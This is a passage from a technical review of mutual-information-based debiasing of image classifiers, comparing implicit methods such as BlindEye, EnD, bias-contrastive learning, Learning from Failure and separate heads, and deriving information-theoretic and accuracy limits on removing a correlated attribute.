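Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, measured how accurate estimation currently is on real images. They paired images according to their classes so that the true mutual information was known, ranging from 0 to 2.3 nats. On raw MNIST pixels, MINE was off by 0.24 to 0.40 nats whenever the true value was 0.5 or more. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they used features from a trained network instead of pixels, and MINE's error was at most 0.02 nats with 16 features and 0.05 with 512.

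No estimator did best in every test. On the 16 CIFAR-10 features, a classical nearest-neighbour method was even more accurate than MINE, with errors of 0.01 or less, but it exceeded the time limit with 512 features. A newer estimator based on diffusion models was off by 0.12 to 0.23 nats on the 16 features when the true value was above zero, and it failed numerically with 512. It did better than MINE in some tests with high mutual information.

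The CIFAR-10 figures are encouraging for debiasing because Z is also a set of learned features, but they probably overstate how accurate the estimators would be in that setting. Foresti and colleagues used features from a network trained in the ordinary way and measured their information about the class, which is easy to predict from such features. A debiasing penalty changes the features at every step in whatever direction lowers the estimate, so training will find features for which the estimate is too low.

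### Measurement error and the conflict with the label

Estimation error is the gap between the penalty's value and the true I(Z;A). The conflict with the label is a separate problem that would remain even if the penalty measured I(Z;A) exactly. Elazar and Goldberg's balanced tweets had estimation error without this conflict. The label gave no information about the author's race, so predicting it did not require Z to contain any, but adversarial training still left some in Z.

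The ideal classifier at q = 0.95 has only the second problem. Even a perfect estimator returns 0.714 bits for it, and training can reduce that penalty only by making Z less predictive of the label. A more accurate estimator can even increase the penalty. The poorly calibrated adversary from the earlier calculation adds 0.578 bits to the ideal classifier's loss (before multiplying by λ), while an exact estimator adds 0.714. CLUB adds 1.912.

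## Implicit methods that never compute mutual information

Many debiasing methods have no term for I(Z;A) in their loss. Li and colleagues group four of them as "implicit mutual information minimisation": BlindEye, EnD, Learning from Failure (LfF) and domain-independent training. They also test a fifth method, bias-contrastive learning (BCL). Their paper describes the implicit methods in one passage as reducing the mutual information between the learned features and the attribute, I(Z;A), and in another as reducing the mutual information between the attribute and the classification target, which is closer to I(Y;A).

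The ideal classifier from the running example, which has I(Z;A) = 0.714 bits at q = 0.95, helps check whether a method acts like a marginal penalty. A method does so if its training objective penalises this classifier. If the objective is fully compatible with the classifier, the method can succeed without bringing I(Z;A) near zero.

### BlindEye and the uniform attribute classifier

Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker (2018), in *Turning a Blind Eye*, introduced BlindEye for photographs of faces. Like other adversarial methods, it alternates between improving an attribute classifier and updating the main network to lower the task loss plus a weighted confusion loss:

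confusion loss = −(1/n) Σ log r(a|z)

The sum runs over the n possible attribute values, and r(a|z) is the probability the attribute classifier gives to each. The loss is lowest when all the probabilities are equal. The true attribute does not appear in the formula, so a conflicting sample and an aligned sample with the same features receive the same gradient. Gradient reversal, by contrast, also rewards the encoder when the classifier confidently predicts the wrong attribute.

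With the ideal classifier at q = 0.95, a good attribute classifier gives the matching colour a probability of 95 per cent. The confusion loss is then −½ log₂ 0.95 − ½ log₂ 0.05 = 2.198 bits, and the encoder can reduce it to the minimum of 1 bit only by making Z less informative about the label. If both colours are equally common and the attribute classifier is the best possible one, its output is uniform for every image exactly when I(Z;A) = 0.

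BlindEye therefore does minimise mutual information, in much the same way as Kim and colleagues' method, whose entropy term also favours a uniform output. Yet Li and colleagues classify Kim and colleagues' method as explicit.

Alvi and colleagues trained gender classifiers on celebrity photographs in which all the women were young and all the men older, then tested them on faces with balanced ages. BlindEye raised accuracy from 70 to 86 per cent, and from 62 to 82 per cent when they reversed the age pattern. *EnD* (Tartaglione, Barbano and Grangetto, 2021) reports much smaller gains for BlindEye on similar splits, from 84.4 to 85.6 per cent and from 69.8 to 69.9 per cent. The two papers used different test sets and networks, and Alvi and colleagues started from a network already trained on faces.

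In another experiment, Alvi and colleagues removed three attributes at once from networks trained to predict age, gender, ancestral origin or head pose. The attribute labels could come from separate datasets, which is a practical advantage. Accuracy on the main task fell only for age, from 79 to 74 per cent. Age was also the label that correlated strongly with gender in the training data.

### EnD and the angles between features

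EnD, short for "entangling and disentangling", needs no second network. It scales every feature vector to length 1 and compares directions using the cosine, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for orthogonal ones. It adds two weighted terms to the task loss:

- The disentangling term is the average absolute cosine between images with the same attribute.
- The entangling term is 1 minus the average cosine between images of the same class with different attributes.

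In the running example, the disentangling term pushes a green low digit away from other green images, which are mostly high digits. The entangling term pulls it towards the red low digits.

Li and colleagues mention only the disentangling term. They argue that pushing apart the features of images with the same attribute raises H(Z|A). But I(Z;A) = H(Z) − H(Z|A), so raising H(Z|A) lowers the mutual information only if H(Z) does not rise by as much.

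Suppose the ideal classifier uses two orthogonal directions, one per class, and another representation uses four, one for each combination of class and colour. At q = 0.95, two random red images map to the same direction with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 in both cases. Both representations therefore have a disentangling term of about 0.905 and an H(Z|A) of 0.286 bits. Yet the four-direction representation reveals the colour completely, with I(Z;A) = 1 bit, compared with 0.714 bits for the ideal classifier.

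The entangling term does distinguish them, since it is 0 for the ideal classifier and 1 for the other representation. It reaches zero only when the representations of all images in a class point in the same direction, regardless of colour. The directions then carry no information about colour within a class, which is the conditional requirement I(Z;A|Y) = 0 rather than the marginal requirement I(Z;A) = 0.

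Tartaglione and colleagues tested the terms separately on Biased MNIST, which puts the digits on coloured backgrounds. When 99.7 per cent of training images had the colour matching their digit, ordinary training reached 33.4 per cent accuracy on a test set where colour was unrelated to the digit. The disentangling term alone raised this to 45.7 per cent, the entangling term alone to 75.4, and both together to 83.7. Most of the gain therefore came from the entangling term, which Li and colleagues leave out of their description.

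EnD also helped on 898 chest radiographs from two hospitals, one with mostly COVID-positive patients and the other with mostly negative ones. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative patients, rose from 64.6 to 72.2 per cent at the first hospital and from 69.9 to 75.9 at the second.

### Bias-contrastive learning

Hong and Yang (2021), in *Unbiased Classification Through Bias-Contrastive and Bias-Balanced Learning*, build on the same idea as the entangling term. For each image i, the partners j are the images of the same class with a different attribute. The loss is

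−average over j of log [exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢ·zₖ/τ)]

where the sum runs over all other images in the batch, the features z have length 1, and τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between similarities. The loss falls when an image is closer to its partners than to everything else. Images with the same class and the same attribute count as part of "everything else", so Hong and Yang add the ordinary classification loss to keep whole classes together. Training with both losses at once gave 97.4 per cent on Biased MNIST at 99.5 per cent matching colours, compared with 92.4 when they trained the features first and the classifier head afterwards.

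The partners of a red low digit are the green low digits, so every aligned image needs conflicting images as partners. Because conflicting images are rare, BCL includes a form of rebalancing that draws them more often, up to a limit. With the limit of ten that Hong and Yang used in their digit experiments, the share of conflicting images in the running example would rise from 5 to about 34 per cent.

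The loss is unusual because it encourages higher mutual information. Hong and Yang show in their appendix that lowering the loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the features of two partners. They infer that the encoder keeps the class and discards the attribute, since partners share only the class.

The dot product discourages features from recording colour because it rewards partners for having similar features, not merely predictable ones. Mutual information alone would favour recording colour. With two colours, the partner of a red image is always green, so one image's colour determines the other's. Features that record both class and colour therefore give 2 bits of mutual information between partners, while features that record only the class give 1 bit.

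Hong and Yang also argue that, as τ approaches zero, the loss penalises a feature space only when some other image is closer than a partner. The loss then does not penalise the ideal classifier, although the classifier's I(Z;A) is still 0.714 bits. They contrast this with EnD, whose disentangling term keeps penalising images with the same attribute after the network has learned the right features.

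### Learning from Failure

Unlike the methods so far, which act on the features and need attribute labels, LfF, by Nam and colleagues, only reweights the samples and needs no such labels. It relies on the observation that networks learn easy shortcuts first, so the loss on aligned samples falls quickly while the loss on conflicting samples initially rises.

LfF trains two networks together. The first is deliberately biased and uses the generalised cross-entropy loss (1 − pᵍ)/g, where p is the probability given to the correct label and g is a number between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary gradient multiplied by pᵍ, so samples that the network already gets right have more influence. The second network is the one meant for use. It trains on the ordinary loss, with each sample weighted by

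weight = biased network's loss / (biased network's loss + second network's loss)

Suppose the biased network assigns a probability of 2 per cent to the correct label of a conflicting image, and the second network assigns 60 per cent. Their losses are 3.91 and 0.51, so the image's weight is 0.88. An aligned image with probabilities of 99 and 90 per cent has a weight of only 0.09. If every image of each kind in the running example had the same weight as these, aligned images would make up about 65 per cent of the total weight instead of 95 per cent, and I(Y;A) would drop from 0.714 to about 0.07 bits.

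That fits Li and colleagues' second description, in which the method reduces the information between attribute and target, but not their first. LfF's loss does not penalise a representation for containing colour, which the classifier head may ignore. *BLIND* (2022) makes a similar distinction. Its method trains an attribute predictor but uses it only to set sample weights, which the paper calls "fundamentally different" from reversing gradients to remove information.

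Nam and colleagues tested LfF on the coloured digits at the same four aligned shares as ordinary training. They also used Corrupted CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in which each class usually has its own type of corruption, such as blur or noise. The figures are percentage accuracies on test sets where attribute and label are unrelated. Group DRO requires attribute labels and minimises the loss of the worst group.

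| Aligned share | Digits, ordinary | Digits, LfF | Digits, Group DRO | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, LfF | CIFAR-10, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 77.6 | 85.4 | 84.5 | 45.2 | 60.0 | 53.2 |
| 98 | 62.3 | 80.5 | 76.3 | 30.2 | 49.4 | 40.2 |
| 99 | 50.3 | 74.0 | 71.3 | 22.7 | 41.4 | 32.1 |
| 99.5 | 35.3 | 63.4 | 59.7 | 17.9 | 31.7 | 29.3 |

LfF did better than Group DRO throughout the table despite having no attribute labels. As the correlation rose, its gain on the digits grew from 8 points to 28, but its accuracy still fell by 22 points.

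The result depends heavily on the first network being biased enough. When Nam and colleagues trained it with ordinary cross-entropy at the 99 per cent share, accuracy on the digits was 49.9 per cent, no better than ordinary training. A network trained this way learns some of the digit's shape, so it classifies some conflicting images correctly and gives them too little weight. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022) finds that even LfF's biased network is not biased enough, and its method filters out suspected conflicting samples before training that network.

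Hong and Yang also found LfF unstable on Biased MNIST. When colour matched the label in 99.5 per cent of training images, LfF raised accuracy from 74.5 to 90.3 per cent. At 99.7 per cent, its accuracy averaged 63.7 per cent over three runs, with a standard error of 20.3 points. At 90 per cent, it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

### Separate classifiers and the comparison with adversaries

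*Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (Wang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) describes domain-independent training, which gives the network one shared encoder and a separate classifier head for each attribute value. In the running example, red images train the red head and green images train the green head. All the images that train a given head have the same colour, so colour cannot help that head separate the classes. The red head can learn what high digits look like only from the few conflicting images, such as a red 7.

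Each head still learns that one class is much more common. Let s be the evidence from shape, in log-odds, that a digit is high. In an idealised case, the red head outputs s + ln(0.05/0.95) = s − 2.94, and the green head outputs s + 2.94. For a red 7 with s = 2, the red head outputs −0.94 and wrongly predicts "low". Adding the two scores cancels the offsets and gives 2s = 4, so the prediction is "high". Wang and colleagues add the heads' scores at test time, so the method does not need the attribute of a test image.

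They compared this method with adversarial removal on CIFAR-10S, a dataset of ten object classes. In five classes, 95 per cent of the training images were in colour and the rest were greyscale. The other five classes had the reverse proportions. This correlation is as strong as in the running example at q = 0.95. The test set contained every image in both colour and greyscale. They also tested the methods on CelebA with gender as the attribute, using average precision weighted so that men and women counted equally.

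| Method | CIFAR-10S accuracy | CelebA average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.5 | 74.7 |
| Oversampling rare combinations | 89.1 | 77.6 |
| Adversary, uniform output as in BlindEye | 83.8 | 71.9 |
| Adversary, gradient reversal | 84.1 | not reported |
| Separate heads, matching head only | 88.9 | 73.8 |
| Separate heads, scores added | 92.0 | 76.3 |

Both adversaries did worse than no debiasing, even though they removed only part of the information. After adversarial training, a new linear classifier could still tell colour from greyscale features 78.2 per cent of the time, down from 99.0. Wang and colleagues found that the adversary blurred the boundaries between object classes as well as the one between colour and greyscale.

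Part of the damage may be unrelated to the correlation. Wang and colleagues trained a network only on colour images, so it had no shortcut to learn, but a linear classifier could still use its features to separate colour from greyscale images with 82 per cent accuracy. Features useful for recognising objects apparently reveal this attribute anyway, and removing it harms them.

The CelebA result for the adversary calls for some caution because Wang and colleagues considered only runs in which the gender classifier's accuracy fell by at least one percentage point. They excluded the other runs as essentially ordinary training, so the result leaves out very weak penalties. Oversampling also beat separate heads on CelebA, where the average skew was 80 per cent and the dataset was large enough to limit overfitting to repeated images.

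Hong and Yang's experiments on Biased MNIST support the ranking of separate heads above an adversary. These are their accuracies on digits with unrelated background colours:

| Matching share | Ordinary | Kim and colleagues (adversary) | Separate heads | EnD | BCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 98.6 |
| 99 | 90.8 | 86.0 | 96.9 | 94.8 | 97.7 |
| 99.5 | 79.5 | 72.5 | 89.8 | 94.0 | 97.4 |

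The adversary again did worse than ordinary training, unlike in Kim and colleagues' own experiments with coloured digits. Hong and Yang were testing a rival to their own method. They chose the best training epoch using images with random background colours, which are not always available in practice, but they did this for every method in the table, including the adversary.

### How well the grouping fits

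Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023) give evidence for their label in *SABAF*, an extended version of their paper. They used MINE to estimate I(Z;A) across a range of strong correlations in CelebA. On average over that range, LfF lowered I(Z;A) by about 27 per cent compared with ordinary training. EnD, BCL and domain-independent training lowered it by about 20 per cent, as did the two explicit methods tested. On the Adult census data the reductions were 11 to 16 per cent, again with no clear gap between implicit and explicit methods. The comparison did not include BlindEye.

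However, a fall in I(Z;A) is weak evidence of how a method works. In the running example, I(Z;A) falls from 1 bit to 0.714 bits when a network switches from copying the colour to recognising the digit, whatever caused the switch. Plain oversampling could cause the same fall, so it would have been a useful control.

I(Z;A) also need not fall. An encoder that records both shape and colour has I(Z;A) = 1 bit, but under LfF or domain-independent training it can still support a classifier that uses only shape. "Implicit minimisation" is therefore accurate for BlindEye and partly accurate for EnD. BCL has to reduce the dependence between Z and A only within each class. LfF and domain-independent training may lower I(Z;A) as a side effect.

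### What remains without conflicting samples

All five methods need conflicting samples to separate shape from colour, but they lose different parts of their training signal when q = 1.

| Method | Compatible with the ideal classifier at q = 0.95? | Training signal left at q = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| BlindEye | No | The confusion loss, which now opposes any feature that predicts the class |
| EnD | Entangling term only | The disentangling term, which pushes images of the same class apart |
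| BCL | Yes, as τ approaches zero | The ordinary classification loss, because no image has a partner |
| LfF | Yes | Weights that no longer identify conflicting images |
| Domain-independent training | Yes | Heads that each see only one class |

Tartaglione and colleagues acknowledge that the entangling term cannot be used without suitable pairs, and recommend falling back on the disentangling term, with a smaller benefit. In the two-class example at q = 1, the disentangling term cannot favour shape, because all red images are low digits and all green images are high digits.

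Nam and colleagues state that LfF assumes conflicting samples exist. Without them, both networks can fit every training image by colour. The weights may still vary, but the larger ones go to aligned images that the biased network fits less well, perhaps because their colour is unusual.

With a separate head for each color, the red head can always predict "low" and the green head "high", which gives a perfect training score without any information from the encoder. Adding the two heads' scores at test time then cancels these predictions, so the sum can't distinguish the digits.

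## Why removing a predictive attribute also removes the label

The conflict between the penalty and the label comes from the data, and Li and colleagues express it as an inequality that holds for every representation:

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;A) + H(Y|A)

The left-hand side is the information Z carries about the label. On the right, the data fix H(Y|A), so training can change only I(Z;A). If a penalty reduces I(Z;A) to zero, Z can carry at most H(Y|A) bits about the label. At q = 0.95, that is 0.286 bits, but predicting every label correctly requires 1 bit.

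### Proof of the bound

Li and colleagues prove the inequality using interaction information. A shorter proof uses I(Z;Y,A), the information Z carries about the label and the attribute together.

1. I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;Y,A), because Z carries at least as much information about the pair as about the label alone.
2. I(Z;Y,A) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;Y|A), by the chain rule. The first term is what Z reveals about the colour, and the second is what it adds about the class for someone who already knows the colour.
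3. I(Z;Y|A) ≤ H(Y|A), because Z cannot remove more uncertainty about the class than the colour leaves.

The proof requires all the quantities to come from the same data distribution, but it assumes nothing about the network, the loss or the type of data.

Privacy researchers have the same inequality. They ask how much useful data someone can publish without revealing related private data. Zamani, Oechtering and Skoglund (2022), in *Bounds for Privacy-Utility Trade-off with Non-zero Leakage*, derive the limit from an exact identity, which in the notation used here is

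I(Z;Y) = I(Z;A) + H(Y|A) − H(Y|Z,A) − I(Z;A|Y)

The bound leaves out the last two terms. H(Y|Z,A) is the uncertainty about the class that remains when both Z and the colour are known, and I(Z;A|Y) is the dependence between Z and the colour within each class. Both are zero for the ideal classifier, so it meets the bound exactly, with 1 = 0.714 + 0.286. For a representation that copies the colour, each term is 0.286 bits, so the bound is 1.286 bits while the true value is 0.714.

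When the correlation is perfect, H(Y|A) = 0 and the bound becomes I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;A). A representation with no information about the attribute therefore has none about the label, and no classifier head can do better than guessing. In the running example at q = 1, "green" and "high" describe the same training images, so removing one from the representation also removes the other.

An encoder can remove the attribute and still keep part of the label when the label determines the attribute but the attribute doesn't determine the label. Suppose the task is to name all ten digits, with every low digit red and every high digit green. Knowing the colour still leaves five possible digits, or log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of uncertainty. An encoder can record only the digit's position within its half, treating 0 and 5 alike, 1 and 6 alike, and so on. Its output is independent of colour and contains all 2.32 bits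 that the bound allows. Zamani and colleagues prove that the bound is always attainable when the label determines the attribute. In this example, independence removes only the one bit that separates low digits from high ones, but that bit is the whole label in the two-class task.

### The limit on accuracy

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) gives a limit in terms of error rates instead of bits. The paper is about fairness, so the attribute divides people into two groups. A group's base rate is the share of its members in the positive class. If a classifier predicts the positive class equally often in both groups, the groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

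In the running example at q = 0.95, the groups are the two colours. High digits make up 95 per cent of the green images and 5 per cent of the red ones, a gap of 0.9. If the classifier's predictions are independent of colour, it labels the same share r of green and red images "high". It must misclassify at least 0.95 − r of the green images and at least r − 0.05 of the red ones. These two error rates add up to at least 0.9 for any r. The colours are equally common, so the overall error is at least 45 per cent and training accuracy is at most 55 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for always giving the same answer.

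Some attributes in real datasets are almost as predictive. According to Li and colleagues, 66 per cent of the women in CelebA wear heavy make-up, compared with 0.28 per cent of the men. If a make-up classifier's predictions are independent of sex, its error rates for men and women must add up to at least 66 per cent. It loses the least overall accuracy by classifying all the women correctly and labelling two thirds of the men as heavily made up. Its accuracy is then about 73 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for answering "no" for everyone.

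Partial independence reduces accuracy less than full independence does. Zhao and Gordon show that the lower limit on the sum of the two groups' error rates falls by the difference between their rates of positive predictions. If the digit classifier answers "high" for 70 per cent of green images and 30 per cent of red ones, the limit falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and the highest possible accuracy rises to 75 per cent. The ideal classifier's rates differ by the full 0.9, so its limit is zero. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, therefore argue for matching the groups' representations within each class, which allows the rates to differ.

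Zhao and Gordon also trained income classifiers on the Adult census data, using gender as the attribute and increasing the adversary's weight from one classifier to the next. The base rates were 31.0 per cent for men and 11.3 per cent for women, a gap of 19.7 percentage points.

| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' errors | Gap in positive predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 |
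| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 |

The results agree with the theorem, but the theorem does not explain the rise in error. Complete independence would require the errors to add up to at least 0.197, and the network without an adversary was already at 0.275. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 barely changed the gap in predictions but increased the overall error by 3.5 percentage points. Much of the added error at the highest weight therefore probably came from the training process. On data like these, where income depends only weakly on gender, the unavoidable conflict is small.

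### The most label information an independent representation can hold

The bound of Li and colleagues is correct but can be loose. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, calculate the exact maximum for a two-valued label and a two-valued attribute. If Z is independent of A, the most information it can carry about the label is

H(Y) − Δ · H(A)

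where Δ is the gap in base rates. At q = 0.95, this is 1 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.10 bits, about a third of the 0.286 bits that the bound allows.

An encoder with three possible outputs reaches this maximum. It outputs "high" or "low" for a few images and "undecided" for the rest. The table shows how it would sort 10,000 training images.

| Output | Green high digits | Red high digits | Green low digits | Red low digits | Total |
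|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "High" | 250 | 250 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| "Low" | 0 | 0 | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| "Undecided" | 4,500 | 0 | 0 | 4,500 | 9,000 |

Every row contains as many green images as red ones, so the output carries no information about colour. It determines the label for 1,000 images and carries no information about the label for the other 9,000, half of which are high digits. On average, it provides 0.10 bits of label information per image. If the classifier guesses the label of each undecided image, it gets 5,500 images right, which equals the 55 per cent limit.

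No other encoder whose output is independent of color can do better. Independence means that, for any output z, half the images with that output are green and half are red. Let a be the share of high digits among the green ones and b the share among the red ones. High digits then make up (a + b)/2 of the images with output z, so the entropy of the class given z is at least |a − b| bits. Averaged over all outputs, a is 0.95 and b is 0.05, so at least 0.9 bits of uncertainty about the class remain.

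For other values of q, the exact maximum is 2(1 − q) bits. This is twice the share of conflicting images, because each conflicting image can be paired with one aligned image of the same class and the other colour.

| Agreement rate q | Bound of Li and colleagues (bits) | Exact maximum (bits) | Highest training accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.200 | 60 |
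| 0.95 | 0.286 | 0.100 | 55 |
| 0.99 | 0.081 | 0.020 | 51 |
| 0.999 | 0.011 | 0.002 | 50.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The three-output encoder has to use the colour to make its output independent of colour. It outputs "high" for every red 7 but for only one in 19 green 7s, and outputs "undecided" for the rest. A penalty meant to stop the network from using colour therefore rewards an encoder that gives the same shape different outputs depending on its colour.

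An encoder that uses only shape cannot retain even the 0.10 bits. Suppose it gives some output to a share s of the high digits and a share t of the low digits, whatever their colour. That output occurs for 0.95s + 0.05t of the green images and 0.05s + 0.95t of the red ones. Independence from colour requires these shares to be equal, which happens only if s = t, and then the output carries no information about the class. The same argument works for every q except 0.5, so even under a mild correlation, an encoder that ignores colour must lose all class information to be exactly independent of colour. Asoodeh, Alajaji and Linder (2015), in *Notes on Information-Theoretic Privacy*, prove the general result for any two dependent binary variables when Z is computed from the label alone.

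*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) notes an equivalent result from fairness research. With a two-class label, a score can be independent of the attribute both overall and within each class only if the groups have equal base rates or the score is useless for prediction. An encoder that uses only shape is already independent of the attribute within each class, so also requiring overall independence makes it useless for prediction.

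When the label has more classes, some label information can survive exact independence from the attribute. This is possible exactly when the table of probabilities P(a|y), with one column for each class, has linearly dependent columns (*On Perfect Privacy*, 2017). Ten digits in two colours always meet this condition, because there are more classes than colours. The condition fails for ten digits in ten colours if each digit has its own colour 95 per cent of the time and otherwise takes one of the other colours at random. In that case, exact independence would again leave an encoder that uses only shape with no information about the digit.

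### What the penalised objective prefers

Training with a weighted penalty does not require Z and A to be exactly independent, and it can stop at any compromise between the task loss and λ · I(Z;A). With the best possible classifier head, the task loss equals H(Y|Z), the uncertainty about the label that remains once Z is known. Comparing the objective's value for three simple solutions shows which kind it favours. The values are given below in bits, with h = H(Y|A).

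| Representation | Task loss | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature (Z = Y) | 0 | λ(1 − h) | λ(1 − h) |
| Attribute (Z = A) | h | λ | h + λ |
| Constant | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The total loss is always (1 + λ)h lower for the core feature than for the attribute. The task loss contributes h of this difference, because colour gives the wrong answer on conflicting images. The penalty contributes the other λh, because shape predicts colour less well than colour itself does. The penalty therefore favours the core feature over the attribute, even though it penalises both.

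Zhao, Dan and colleagues show that this charge is the lowest possible for a representation that keeps all the label information. The bound of Li and colleagues leads to a stronger and more favourable conclusion. Rearranged, it becomes

H(Y|Z) + I(Z;A) ≥ I(Y;A) = 1 − h

The inequality that limits the penalty also implies that, for λ up to 1, no representation achieves a lower objective than the core feature. At λ = 1, the left-hand side of the inequality is the whole objective, and the core feature reaches its minimum. For smaller λ, the objective equals λ times the left-hand side plus (1 − λ)H(Y|Z). The second term is never negative, so the core feature is still optimal.

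The guarantee does not say how large the advantage is. These are the costs at λ = 1, where the constant always costs 1 bit:

| Agreement rate q | Core feature | Attribute | Core feature's advantage over the attribute | λ above which the constant beats the core feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.531 | 1.469 | 0.938 | 1.88 |
| 0.95 | 0.714 | 1.286 | 0.573 | 1.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.919 | 1.081 | 0.162 | 1.09 |
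| 0.999 | 0.989 | 1.011 | 0.023 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When the attribute and the label are perfectly correlated (q = 1), the core feature and the attribute both incur a penalty of exactly λ. The penalty therefore doesn't favour shape over colour, and whatever makes colour easier to learn in ordinary training still applies. Reducing I(Z;A) to zero would also remove the label information from Z. Changing λ cannot help, because the two features remain tied for any value below 1, and a constant representation scores better than either for any value above 1.

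The core feature's advantage shrinks towards zero as the correlation between colour and class becomes perfect. At q = 0.999, the core feature is still the best solution, but its advantage at λ = 1 is only 0.023 bits per image. That advantage comes entirely from the ten images in every 10,000 whose colour conflicts with their class. A network can use colour for the other 9,990 and memorise those ten, which removes the task-loss part of the advantage. Its representation then determines both class and colour, so its penalty is λ, only λh more than the core feature's.

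At λ = 1, this remaining difference is 0.011 bits, or 0.008 nats. In the benchmark by Foresti and colleagues, MINE's error on features of real photographs was as large as 0.02 nats, even with only 16 features. An error that large could hide the difference, although errors that affect both representations equally would cancel. At q = 0.95, the corresponding difference is 0.199 nats, which is much easier to detect.

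A larger λ increases the advantage but cannot restore it, because λ has to stay below 1/(1 − h) or the constant scores best. At that limit the advantage is 0.69 bits for q = 0.95, 0.17 for q = 0.99 and 0.02 for q = 0.999.

**Collapse under a large penalty.** At q = 0.95, the core feature has a total loss of 0.714λ. When λ is above 1.40, this exceeds the loss of 1 for a constant representation, which carries no information about the image. If the encoder can read colour, the core feature stops being optimal at a smaller λ. The three-output encoder has zero penalty, so its total loss is 0.9 bits at every λ, which is lower than the core feature's when λ is above 1.26.

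The penalty is useful for a range of λ below these values. The constant beats the attribute when λ is above 1 − h, or 0.714 at q = 0.95. Between 0.714 and 1.40, learning shape is better than learning nothing, which is better than using colour. At q = 0.99 the range shrinks to between 0.92 and 1.09, and at q = 1 it disappears.

These thresholds assume an exact measurement of I(Z;A). With CLUB's estimate of 1.912 bits for the ideal classifier, the constant would achieve a better objective at any λ above 0.52. A weak adversary underestimates I(Z;A), which raises the threshold. A value of λ that works with one estimator may therefore cause collapse with another.

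Lowering λ can fix this kind of collapse, but not the contradiction or the vanishing margin. A network can also fall to chance when the objective does not favour a constant. Elazar and Goldberg's emoji classifier did so on balanced data, where the label and the attribute do not conflict, so the optimisation must have been the cause.

### Training data and test data

One could object that all these limits apply to the training distribution, while the aim is to perform well on other distributions. Low training accuracy might be acceptable if the network works on digits in random colours.

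The objection is right that the bound alone does not rule out good test performance under perfect correlation. At q = 1, a network that recognises only shape has I(Z;Y) = I(Z;A) = 1 bit on the training data, which satisfies the inequality, and it classifies a balanced test set perfectly. The bound excludes only representations that carry label information while keeping I(Z;A) low on the training data.

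Li and colleagues nevertheless use the bound to explain why accuracy on randomly coloured digits declines as the training correlation gets stronger. That step needs a further argument, because their I(Z;Y) describes the training data, while their accuracy is measured on digits with random colours. They acknowledge that the bound limits only the best attainable performance. An ordinary network keeps plenty of information about colour, so the bound hardly restricts it. It still fails on randomly coloured digits because it learned to predict the label from colour.

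Under exact independence, though, the training limit does affect test accuracy. Assume that images of a given class and colour look the same in training and testing, and that only the proportions change. Consider a classifier at q = 0.95 that gets every conflicting image right. Let e be its error rate on green high digits and f its error rate on red low digits. It answers "high" for 0.95(1 − e) of the green training images and 0.05 + 0.95f of the red ones. Independence requires these to be equal, so e + f = 0.947, and mistakes on conflicting images would only increase this sum. In a balanced test set, each combination of class and colour makes up a quarter of the images, so the error is at least 0.947/4, or 23.7 per cent.

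Exact independence in training therefore limits accuracy on the balanced set to 76.3 per cent. That is much better than 55, so the objection has some force, but a classifier that uses only shape could reach 100. The three-output encoder attains the limit, and its accuracy on different test sets shows how it does so:

| Classifier | Training data | Balanced test set | Inverted test set |
|---|---|---|---|
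| Ideal shape classifier | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Three-output encoder with guesses | 55 | 76.3 | 97.6 |
| Colour only | 95 | 50 | 5 |

The three-output encoder does best where the correlation is reversed, because it is always right on conflicting images and mostly guesses on aligned ones. It still depends on colour, but in a different way. An encoder that uses only shape would do worse under exact independence, because it would have no label information and score 50 per cent on all three sets.

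Independence on the training data also does not carry over to other data. On the balanced test set, the three-output encoder gives "high" for half of the red images but for fewer than 3 per cent of the green ones, and I(Z;A) rises from zero in training to 0.376 bits.

Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, prove that no useful representation can avoid this problem in general. For any classifier that does not give everyone the same answer, and any division of people into two groups, there is a population in which one group gets only one answer and the other group gets only the opposite answer. This population is made up of the members of each group who receive the required answer. A representation that allows even one such classifier therefore cannot guarantee equal prediction rates on every population. Li and colleagues point out that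 this result concerns guarantees across all possible tasks and does not rule out independence on a particular one.

Removing an attribute does not always help on new data, even when the core feature is left undamaged. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) studies linear regression with more features than training examples. In its simplest case, the target is 2z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are core features, and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so it provides no direct information about the effect of z₂.

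Among all the models that fit this example, training picks the one with the smallest weights. Without the spurious feature, that model predicts 2z₁ and ignores z₂. With the spurious feature, it predicts z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂. The model that uses the spurious feature is more accurate on new data if α is close to 2 and less accurate if α is negative. The spurious feature adds no information about the target beyond what the core features contain, and removing it leaves those features intact, so the information bound does not explain any accuracy lost by removing it.

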